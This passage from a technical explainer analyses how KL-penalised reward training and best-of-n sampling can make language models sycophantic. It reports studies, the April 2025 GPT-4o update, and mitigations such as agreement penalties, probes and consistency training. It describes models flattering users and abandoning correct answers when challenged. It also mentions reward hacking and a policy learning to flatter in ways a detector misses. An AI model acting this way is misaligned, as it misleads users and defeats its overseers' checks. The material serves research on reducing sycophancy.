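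Under this formula, a slight preference among labellers can also become a strong one in the policy. If labellers prefer agreement to correction 56% of the time, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $(0.56/0.44)^{1/\beta}$. This factor is about 1.27 at $\beta = 1$ but about 11 at $\beta = 0.1$, which would take a policy from agreeing half the time to agreeing 92% of the time. This assumes that training reaches its optimum and that developers don't rescale the reward.

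### When the direction can change

If $\beta$ is large, optimisation is weak and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. The change in agreement is then approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0\big),$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards for agreeing and correcting. Light training therefore follows the average gap, the quantity that labeller bias determines.

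Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few unusual replies can reverse the result. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing reply scores 1, while a correction usually scores 0 but occasionally much more. Suppose one correction in a hundred scores 5 and the reference model agrees half the time. At $\beta = 2$ the policy agrees 60% of the time, because agreement has the higher average reward. At $\beta = 0.5$ it agrees only 3% of the time, because the rare high-scoring corrections get nearly all the weight.

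The reverse case is more worrying. If corrections always scored 1 and one agreeing reply in a hundred scored 5, agreement would fall to 40% at $\beta = 2$ and then rise to 97% at $\beta = 0.5$. A developer who checked only a lightly trained policy would think that training was reducing sycophancy.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar formula. If $U$ is the share of the reference model's replies that score no higher than a given one, the change in agreement is

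$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\,U^{\,n-1}\big).$$

This formula describes the method exactly if no two replies tie, whereas the formula for the tilted distribution assumes perfect training. It uses only each reply's rank, so a top score of 5 gives the same result as a top score of 500. As $n$ grows, the result still depends more and more on which kind of reply is most common among the highest-scoring replies.

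### What reward models actually favour

Shapira and colleagues measured how often the average gap favours agreement, using factual questions from benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed the same language model to write 64 replies agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user. When one user thought that muscle turns into fat without exercise, for example, an agreeing reply said "you're basically right", and a correction said that muscle cannot turn into fat.

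Three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, scored the replies. Replies that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The instructions to support the user may also have made replies sound warmer or more confident, and the team did not control for length or tone. Some prompts had no correct answer, such as one in which the user asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue. The 30 to 40% figure is therefore a rough estimate of how often reward models favour agreement with a mistake.

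A second test did not depend on interpreting the gap. The team divided the prompts by which kind of reply had the higher average score, then applied best-of-n sampling to a language model that had not written those replies. Sycophancy rose with $n$ on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, so the gap predicted the direction of change. The team also found that one published PPO-trained model was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts than the supervised model it came from.

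Newer reward models have the same fault to varying degrees. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the right answer highest when the user suggested no answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it on 24 to 63% of those questions. An older model did worst and a recent model with 8 billion parameters did best, but another recent model of the same size favoured the user's wrong answer 58% of the time, so progress on general benchmarks has not reliably removed the bias.

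### Gaps that labellers did not cause

A policy can become sycophantic even if nobody preferred agreement in the training data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, a family of language models with public training data. The 7-billion-parameter model abandoned correct answers when challenged 12% of the time before direct preference optimisation and 32% afterwards. This training stage uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses to train the policy without a separate reward model.

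An automated judge found agreement with the user slightly less often in the preferred responses (5.9%) than in the rejected ones (6.4%). When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was preferred 10.6% of the time.

Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase in sycophancy to the models that wrote the responses. In nearly half of the data, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote every preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in when challenged. Training on those pairs produced a policy that gave in 35% of the time, and training with the labels reversed lowered the rate to 0.6%.

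Their explanation is that the policy learned a reward for resembling the larger model and not the smaller one. When a user challenges a correct answer, this reward favours giving in, although hardly any of the training pairs contained such a challenge. The covariance formula can still describe what happens once this reward exists, but labeller bias does not explain where the reward came from, and searching the data for flattery would not have revealed the problem.

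Automated judges may also make models more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues interpret their analysis as support for using feedback from explicit rules or other models, which need not inherit people's biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that such feedback can introduce its own bias. They chose values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that they expected to make an automated judge reward agreement, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the judge's scores. The effect was small: inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points more common when the grading instructions emphasised those values than when they suppressed them.

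### What the KL penalty changes

If every agreeing reply scores $g$ points more than every correction, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{g/\beta}$. That factor is above 1 for every positive $g$, so strengthening the penalty by raising $\beta$ makes the increase in sycophancy smaller but cannot reverse it. When sycophancy rises or falls because of a few extreme scores, changing $\beta$ can reverse the direction, but a developer would have to know about those scores to choose the right value.

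The penalty also preserves any sycophancy the reference model already has. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the policy's rate of agreement approaches $p$. If the reference model learned from its demonstrations to agree with 40% of mistaken users, a very strong penalty would leave the policy agreeing with about 40% of them too.

On most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, the average reward favoured correction, so light training should reduce sycophancy on those prompts. The penalty slows this improvement too. If the two scores in the earlier example were swapped, raising $\beta$ from 0.25 to 1 would increase the policy's rate of agreement from 8% to 29%.

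### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues therefore propose changing the reward. They require the policy to agree with a mistaken user no more often than the reference model does. Among policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum $\pi^*$, so that the policy keeps as much as possible of what it would otherwise have learned.

For a yes-or-no trait, the answer follows from splitting the divergence into parts. Let $q$ be the new policy's rate of agreement and $q^*$ the rate under $\pi^*$. Then

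$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = q\log\frac{q}{q^*} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-q^*} + q\,D_1 + (1-q)\,D_0,$$

where $D_1$ measures how far the relative proportions of the agreeing replies differ from those in $\pi^*$, and $D_0$ does the same for corrections. Both can be zero if the new policy keeps those proportions. The remaining terms grow as $q$ falls below $q^*$, so the best choice is the highest rate the condition allows, which is $p$. If $\pi^*$ already agrees no more often than the reference model, it needs no change.

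Subtracting a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing reply has exactly this effect. It multiplies all their weights by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$, which leaves their relative proportions unchanged. Agreement returns to the reference rate when $e^{-\lambda/\beta}\,m_1 = m_0$, so the required penalty is

$$\lambda = \max\!\Big(0,\; \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big).$$

If we ignore the nonsense string in the three-response example, $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{0.5/\beta}$, so $\lambda$ is 0.5 at every $\beta$. Subtracting 0.5 from the agreeing reply's score makes it equal to the correction's, which restores the reference model's 40%.

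Calculating a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt would take too much computation, because developers would have to sample and score many replies to each one. Shapira and colleagues show that a single $\lambda$ can keep the average rate of agreement at the reference model's level across all prompts with false beliefs. Agreement could still rise on some of those prompts if it fell on others.

The proof assumes unlimited comparison data and training that reaches the exact optimum, which real training often doesn't. The correction also requires a detector that identifies when a reply agrees with the user. Developers must also know when the user is wrong, because penalizing all agreement would teach the policy to contradict people who are right. Agreement is hard to detect because users often only hint at what they believe, and a reply can endorse a view by leaving out the evidence against it.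 A policy trained against an imperfect detector could learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

Fein and colleagues identified a direction in a reward model's internal activations that corresponded to agreeing with the user, and removed it. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing some agreement with right ones or causing other harm.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their correction. They cite *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), in which Papadatos and Freedman lowered sycophancy by subtracting a similar penalty from the reward, but only in best-of-n sampling. Reducing sycophancy through training may be harder. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that, in experiments with direct preference optimisation, penalising individual answers did not help, but penalising the policy's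 reliance on an internal direction associated with sycophancy stopped sycophancy from increasing.

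## Sycophancy measured in trained chat models

Under the tilted distribution, a policy should become more sycophantic when agreeing replies tend to earn higher rewards than corrections. A direct test would be to train several policies from one reference model on one reward, each with a different $\beta$, and ask them all about the same mistakes. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Shapira and colleagues call the earlier evidence mostly observational, because it rarely separates the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm. Researchers have measured how sycophancy changes with model size, training stage, training time and choice of reward, so the penalty's effect still has to be inferred.

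### Sycophancy before reward training

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues tested Anthropic models with multiple-choice questions from users who first described themselves. One user describes himself as a doctoral student who thinks private firms have too much influence over language research, then asks whether the model agrees. The questions covered politics, philosophy and research on language processing. Larger models repeated the user's view more often. The number of reinforcement-learning steps made little difference, and models trained without reinforcement learning were sycophantic too. The paper compared model sizes and step counts but did not compare penalty strengths.

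In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM models, with up to 540 billion parameters, on the same questions. Sycophancy increased with model size and with instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning that uses neither a reward nor a KL penalty. The models would even endorse a false sum if the user endorsed it first, though they rejected it when the user gave no opinion.

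*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of sycophancy across training stages. It tests three open model families whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage. In the challenge test, a user disputes the model's answers to maths and medical questions, and the score is how often the model abandons a correct answer. The opinion test uses the questions from Perez and colleagues, and a score of 50% would be neutral. The advice test averages several measures of how far a model spares the user's feelings, such as by offering emotional validation or accepting a doubtful premise. All scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

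| Test | Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Challenge | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Challenge | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
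| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training (direct preference optimisation or a closely related method) raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. The supervised model's score was already at least 92% of the score after preference training. The largest late increase was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3 on opinions, and it came in a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

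If any of these three supervised models had been the reference, a KL penalty would have kept the policy close to a model that already agreed with the user on 80 to 92% of opinion questions.

Percentage points understate the effect of preference training, because a model that agrees 92% of the time has little room to agree more. Tülu 3's agreement on opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0%, which doubled the odds of agreement from 5.6 to 11.5, and the tilt acts on the odds.

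Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that corresponds to siding with the user, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. In all three model families, the four datasets that activated it most came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. Many of the top examples involved personas and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun". In the preference data, the preferred responses activated the direction more than the rejected ones did, so preference training also favored siding with the user.

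The models in the study are small, and frontier models wrote much of their supervised data. Those frontier models had been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy in the supervised stage may come from them.

### One model, two answers

Blank and colleagues' results seem to contradict this account. They measured a rise from 12% to 32% for OLMo 3 during preference training, while the challenge test above shows a rise of only 3.3 points at that stage.

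Much of the difference probably comes from the wording of the challenge. The 12% and 32% are averages over 11 challenges that name no alternative, such as "Are you sure?" Blank and colleagues also tried six challenges that named a specific wrong option. Against those, the supervised model gave in 97.5% of the time and the later model 96.7%. Preference training made the model give in much more often to vague doubt, but the rate for specific wrong options was already too high to rise much. Yang and colleagues' challenges went on to offer reasons and citations, which makes them more like the challenges that named a wrong option.

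Tülu 3, by contrast, became less sycophantic in both studies. Its rate of giving in to vague challenges fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during preference training. Any claim about whether preference training makes models sycophantic therefore needs to specify the model, the data and the question.

### Anthropic's training runs

Sharma and colleagues measured three forms of sycophancy as Anthropic optimised models against a learned reward. Feedback sycophancy means praising a text more when the user likes it. Answer sycophancy means changing a factual answer to suit the user's belief. Mimicry sycophancy means repeating a user's mistake, such as analysing a John Donne poem as Sylvia Plath's because the user attributed it to her.

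All three forms of sycophancy were common in trained assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user doubted an answer, Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions and GPT-4 on 42%.

The team then applied best-of-$n$ sampling to a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, using Claude 2's reward model to choose among up to 32 responses. Papadatos and Freedman report that answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as $n$ rose, while feedback sycophancy increased. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, feedback and mimicry sycophancy both rose. In a second run, with an older 52-billion-parameter model and a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose and mimicry sycophancy showed no clear trend.

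Mimicry fell under best-of-n sampling and rose under reinforcement learning, although the same reward model scored the responses in both. The two experiments started from different models, reinforcement learning used its own mixture of prompts, and the amount of drift probably differed too. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, choosing among 32 responses gives a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats from the starting model. Sharma and colleagues report neither $\beta$ nor the KL divergence for the reinforcement-learning runs, so nobody can compare the drift in the two experiments. Stronger optimisation could in theory reverse the effect, as the examples with rare high-scoring replies showed, but these runs do not establish that it did.

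Sharma and colleagues suspect that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning contributed to the sycophancy, because the policies were already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. They add that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it out, but the one used in training did not remove it.

Another of their experiments better isolates the effect of the reward. They instructed the helpful-only model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions in their collection, and used different reward models to select among the replies. With Claude 2's reward model, about 75% of the selected replies endorsed the misconception. With an idealised judge that always preferred the truth, about 25% did. The reference distribution and the number of samples were the same, so the difference came from the reward. Drift was at most 7.3 nats in both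 cases, so a limit of that size would have permitted either outcome.

For the remaining 25% of misconceptions, all 4,096 samples must have been sycophantic, since a judge that always prefers the truth would otherwise have chosen a reply that wasn't. The instructed model corrected the user too rarely on these misconceptions for even a perfect reward to help.

### Indirect evidence about drift

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured sycophancy in their experiment with an automated judge. They compared policies whose judge emphasised values such as supportiveness with policies whose judge suppressed them. The gap in inappropriate agreement between the two groups grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000.

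The final rates were 39.9% under emphasising instructions, 37.9% under neutral ones and 36.9% under suppressing ones. Longer training moved the policy further in whichever direction the reward favoured, as the tilted distribution would predict if drift grew during training. However, the experiment varied the instructions, not the penalty, and a random selection of values produced effects in both directions.

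Blank and colleagues come closest to removing the reference model. Direct preference optimisation includes one in its loss, but two of the alternatives they tried, ORPO and SimPO, do not. Models trained with these two methods gave in to 44.1% and 39.2% of vague challenges, compared with 31.6% for the official OLMo 3 model at that stage. The lack of a reference model may not explain the difference, because the four alternatives that keep one ranged from 32% to 45%, and the training settings also differed. ORPO's learning rate, for instance, was eight times as high.

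Some of their other runs produced less sycophantic models with a lower coefficient $\beta$, which should have weakened the pull towards the reference model. Those runs also used a higher learning rate and cut every training response to 20 tokens, so they give almost no evidence about the effect of $\beta$.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a deployed model becoming more sycophantic is GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

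OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is brief and attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines rewards from several sources, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

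An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a correction one point above agreement, while the thumbs reward scores agreement two points above a correction. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined reward favours the correction by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it favours agreement by 0.2 points, although neither reward has changed. A larger $\beta$ would limit how far a policy followed the new combined reward, but that reward would still favour agreement.

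OpenAI released the update although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Most of their concern was with tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to its automated evaluations, which looked good, and to a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like the new model. None of the evaluations it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The trial was weak evidence against the testers' concerns because it partly relied on the same kind of approval that had gone into the reward.

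Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase, give hands-on testing more weight and publish fuller release notes. The first account also describes planned changes to training, including collecting feedback in a way that gives more weight to long-term satisfaction.

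Neither account mentions a KL penalty, a reference model or any measure of drift. OpenAI may or may not have used a penalty in this update, so the case isn't evidence that penalties fail. It does show that rewarding a model for real users' approval can help make it sycophantic at a scale that matters, and that the model can still write well enough to pass a company's other tests.

### Penalising agreement with a probe

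If the reward or the reference model is at fault, the natural remedy is to change one of them. Papadatos and Freedman changed the reward. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations and outputs a sycophancy score $S$, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the original reward $R$:

$$\hat R(y) = R(y) - \lambda\,S(y).$$

The team trained the probe on only 398 labelled examples. Some were opinion questions like those above, but a probe trained on those alone classified all agreement as sycophancy. The team therefore added questions about whether a film review was positive, in which the user was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They chose $\lambda$ so that the sycophancy term varied three-quarters as much as the original reward.

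The chat model OpenChat-3.5 commented on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and best-of-$n$ sampling chose among up to 32 comments. The test measured how much more often the comments were positive when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. This gap grew as $n$ rose with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but shrank with the probe's deduction.

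Best-of-n sampling with a smaller reward model, Starling-RM, reduced the gap even without the probe, and the deduction made it fall faster. Yet Starling-LM, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning against Starling-RM, was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5, the model it started from. In Anthropic's runs, mimicry likewise moved in different directions under best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with the same reward. Papadatos and Freedman tested only best-of-n sampling, and success there does not guarantee success in training.

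The probe's deduction targets sycophantic replies, as does the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived. Raising $\beta$ instead weakens everything the policy would learn from the reward. In the brain-myth example at $\beta = 0.25$, deducting one point from the agreeing reply's reward would lower the policy's rate of agreement from 83% to 8%, below the reference model's 40%.

This advantage depends entirely on the probe. Papadatos and Freedman note that probes can be brittle, and developers need access to the reward model's activations to use this kind.

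### Synthetic data

Wei and colleagues took public language tasks with known answers, added a user's opinion to each prompt, and fine-tuned models to give the right answer whatever the user thought. In a typical prompt, a user who is a professor of linguistics might insist that "this movie rocks!" is a negative review, and the model learns to call it positive.

The skill may not carry over to other subjects. In Papadatos and Freedman's summary of the results, sycophancy in four Flan-PaLM models fell by an average of 20% on questions about language research, with no comparable improvement on politics or philosophy.

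This kind of fine-tuning involves no reward, so its timing matters. If developers do it before reinforcement learning, they can use the improved model as the reference, and the KL penalty then helps preserve the improvement. If they do it afterwards, the fine-tuning has to undo whatever the model learned from the reward.

Adding good examples may be more promising than deleting bad ones. Blank and colleagues used a method that traces behaviour to individual training examples. In earlier work, it had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, but for sycophancy, deleting up to 60,000 of OLMo 3's roughly 260,000 preference pairs had little effect. A random 75,000 pairs from the part of the data that mattered most were enough to produce the full increase in sycophancy, so the signal was spread too thinly to remove by deleting a small set of examples.

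### Consistency training

Consistency training needs no labelled answers. It uses pairs of prompts, such as a plain question and the same question with the user's opinion attached. The model answers the plain version and is then trained to give the same answer to the version with the opinion. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the loss for one target answer $y$ as $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt with the opinion.

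Averaging this loss over the answers that the original model $\pi_0$ gives to the plain prompt $x_0$ makes the connection to the KL penalty visible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x_0)}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = H\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x_0)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x_0)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The entropy term does not depend on the policy, so training minimises a forward KL divergence from a frozen earlier model. An ordinary KL penalty also compares the policy with a frozen earlier model, but it uses the same prompt for both, including the user's opinion. Suppose the frozen model endorses the brain myth 40% of the time when the user says they believe it and 5% of the time when the user only asks about it. The ordinary penalty pulls the policy towards 40%, whereas consistency training pulls it towards 5%.

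A second version of the method matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its answers. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared the two versions, which reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. Training on answers protected better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Training on activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. In both versions the model produces its own targets, so the training data cannot go out of date.

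Consistency training removes only the influence of the user's opinion. A model that treats the brain myth as true will still do so after training, and more consistently. The 2026 paper also cites evidence that the method can make existing misalignment worse. Consistency training does little for requests that have no neutral version. For example, someone who asks for comments on a business plan and has just quit their job to pursue it has already revealed what they hope to hear.

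| Method | What it changes | Effect of applying it more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | How far the policy may move from the reference model on the same prompt | Agreement approaches the reference model's rate |
| Probe penalty | The reward for sycophantic replies | Agreement can fall below the reference model's rate |
| Synthetic data | The model's own habits, through examples with known answers | Agreement falls, perhaps only on similar questions |
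| Consistency training | The prompt that supplies the target | Agreement approaches the rate without the user's opinion |

### Scores in 2026

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree when it shouldn't, and sent them to 14 finished chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. An automated grader decided whether each response failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging. In a sample of 299 responses, the grader matched the majority human label 92% of the time.

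The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst, with some of the Claude models close to zero, so a commercial chat model can have low sycophancy. The comparison does not show how developers achieved this, because testing finished models cannot separate the effects of the data, the reward and any penalty.

On average, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with users who gave little sign of welcoming disagreement, compared with 14.0% of the time with users who seemed open to it.

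Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

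These rates come from synthetic users and messages designed to elicit sycophancy, so they don't estimate how often people encounter it in ordinary use. The newest models compared were Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, so the results don't cover the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

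## Why a penalised model can still lose variety

With any $\beta$ above zero, the best policy gives some probability to every response that the reference model might write. This rules out the total collapse that reward alone would produce, but some responses can still become too rare for any user to see.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give any of ten names when asked to name a cat, and the reward model scores "Luna" 0.1 points above the other nine. The tilted distribution gives "Luna" 11% at $\beta = 1$, 23% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.96% at $\beta = 0.01$. Answering "Luna" every time takes a drift of only $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, compared with 20.7 nats for writing the nonsense string every time in the earlier example of a user with a false belief.

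A model can lose variety with little drift from the reference model if the response it settles on was already common there. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) prints two stories that a preference-trained model wrote about a doctor and a relative, and both are about a Dr. Amelia and her ailing father. If the reference model named the doctor Amelia in one story out of a hundred, a policy that always did so would add 4.6 nats of drift. Repeating an entire story word for word would add far more, because any particular long text is very improbable under the reference model. A penalised model is therefore more likely to repeat ideas than exact sentences.

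### The odds between two responses

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out how much narrowing the objective itself asks for. They divide the tilted distribution's probability for one response by its probability for another. The normalising constant $Z$ cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

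If the reference model writes two responses equally often, only the reward term determines their relative odds in the penalised model. At $\beta = 0.001$, a value used in several recent recipes, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$. Labellers would choose that response only 52.5% of the time, so a barely detectable preference is enough to practically eliminate the other response.

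If two answers have equal rewards, the reward term is zero and their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model, whatever $\beta$ is. This is usually the case for correct answers under verifiable rewards, which score them all alike. If the reference model produces one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the best policy. Lowering $\beta$ makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't change the ratio between the two correct solutions.

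The reference model's own variety therefore matters a great deal, and it can be too low or too high. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model less or more varied than the text it should match, depending on the model and dataset.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, $\beta$ decides which response wins. The two are equally likely when

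$$\beta = \frac{r(y_2)-r(y_1)}{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common response scored 0.75 and a rarer one scored 1. Their log probabilities under the reference model were about −4.05 and −5.95, so the formula puts the balance point at $\beta = 0.25/1.90 \approx 0.13$. As predicted, the simulated policy favoured the common response at $\beta = 0.15$ and the rarer one at $\beta = 0.10$. Setting $\beta$ to the balance point would preserve both, but a real prompt has many good responses, and no single value balances them all.

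### Other divergences

Researchers often attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. They call the reverse form mode-seeking, meaning that it settles on one peak of a distribution, and the forward form mass-covering, meaning that it spreads over all of them. *ARMOR* (2026) gives this explanation for a language model that kept deteriorating under a KL penalty. The reverse divergence penalises a policy for producing outputs that are rare under the reference model, but not for dropping common ones, so the policy can narrow to a few familiar solutions with little penalty.

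The cat example supports the point about the penalty. But the contrast between the two directions comes from a different problem, that of fitting a simple curve, such as a single bell curve, to a distribution with two peaks. The curve cannot match both peaks, so it either covers one or spreads across the gap. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a flexible enough model can match both, and then either direction leads to the same answer. If the tilted distribution has several peaks, a policy that reaches the optimum has them too.

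A forward KL penalty has a different optimum, as described earlier, but it isn't reliably more varied. In the cat example, "Luna" gets these shares:

| $\beta$ | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 32% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 59% |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 91% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 99.1% |

The forward penalty leaves less variety than the reverse penalty at moderate values of $\beta$. It leaves more at small values, where both policies have nearly collapsed.

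When two responses have equal rewards, the forward KL penalty also keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference model. The same is true of every penalty of the form $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ with a strictly convex $f$, a family that includes both directions of the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence. At the optimum, the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ depends only on a response's reward, so the probabilities of two equally good responses change by the same factor. Switching to another divergence in this family therefore cannot make a rare answer more likely relative to an equally good common one.

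These results describe the optimum, but a network partway through training may be far from it, and mode-seeking could still affect how it learns. Changing the divergence might therefore help in practice, though the available evidence suggests that doing so has drawbacks. *SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to preserve variety in training with verifiable rewards by removing the KL penalty, switching to forward KL or another divergence, or changing the penalty's strength during training. These changes can raise the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct, but they often destabilise training, encourage reward hacking or lower the chance that a single attempt is correct. Slocum and colleagues tried divergences ranging from reverse to forward KL, and went no further because anything beyond forward KL produced incoherent text.

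### Collapse between equally good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The prompt asked for a random integer, either 1 or 2, with equal chances. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format, and anything else earned 0. They trained the model with several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the original model already favoured.

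The tilted distribution can explain why these runs did not move towards an even split, but not why they collapsed completely. With equal rewards, the best policy would have kept the original model's mixture of 1s and 2s. Some runs even settled on 2, although the original model preferred 1. Something in training must have pushed the runs away from the best policy.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a mechanism that follows from the simplified policy described earlier, with one adjustable weight per answer. Gradient ascent changes the odds between answers $i$ and $j$ at the rate

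$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,(r_i-\bar r) - p_j\,(r_j-\bar r),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ and $\bar r$ is the current average reward. If both answers are correct and the policy still makes some mistakes, both beat the average by the same amount. The more common one then gains faster, which makes it more common still.

Suppose the policy starts by writing "1" 40% of the time, "2" 20% of the time and a badly formatted answer the remaining 40%. Solving the equations shows that by the time bad formatting has fallen to 0.8%, "1" has risen to 89% and "2" has dropped to 10%. The ratio of "1" to "2" has gone from 2:1 to 9:1, although both answers earn the same reward. The drift slows as mistakes disappear but never quite stops.

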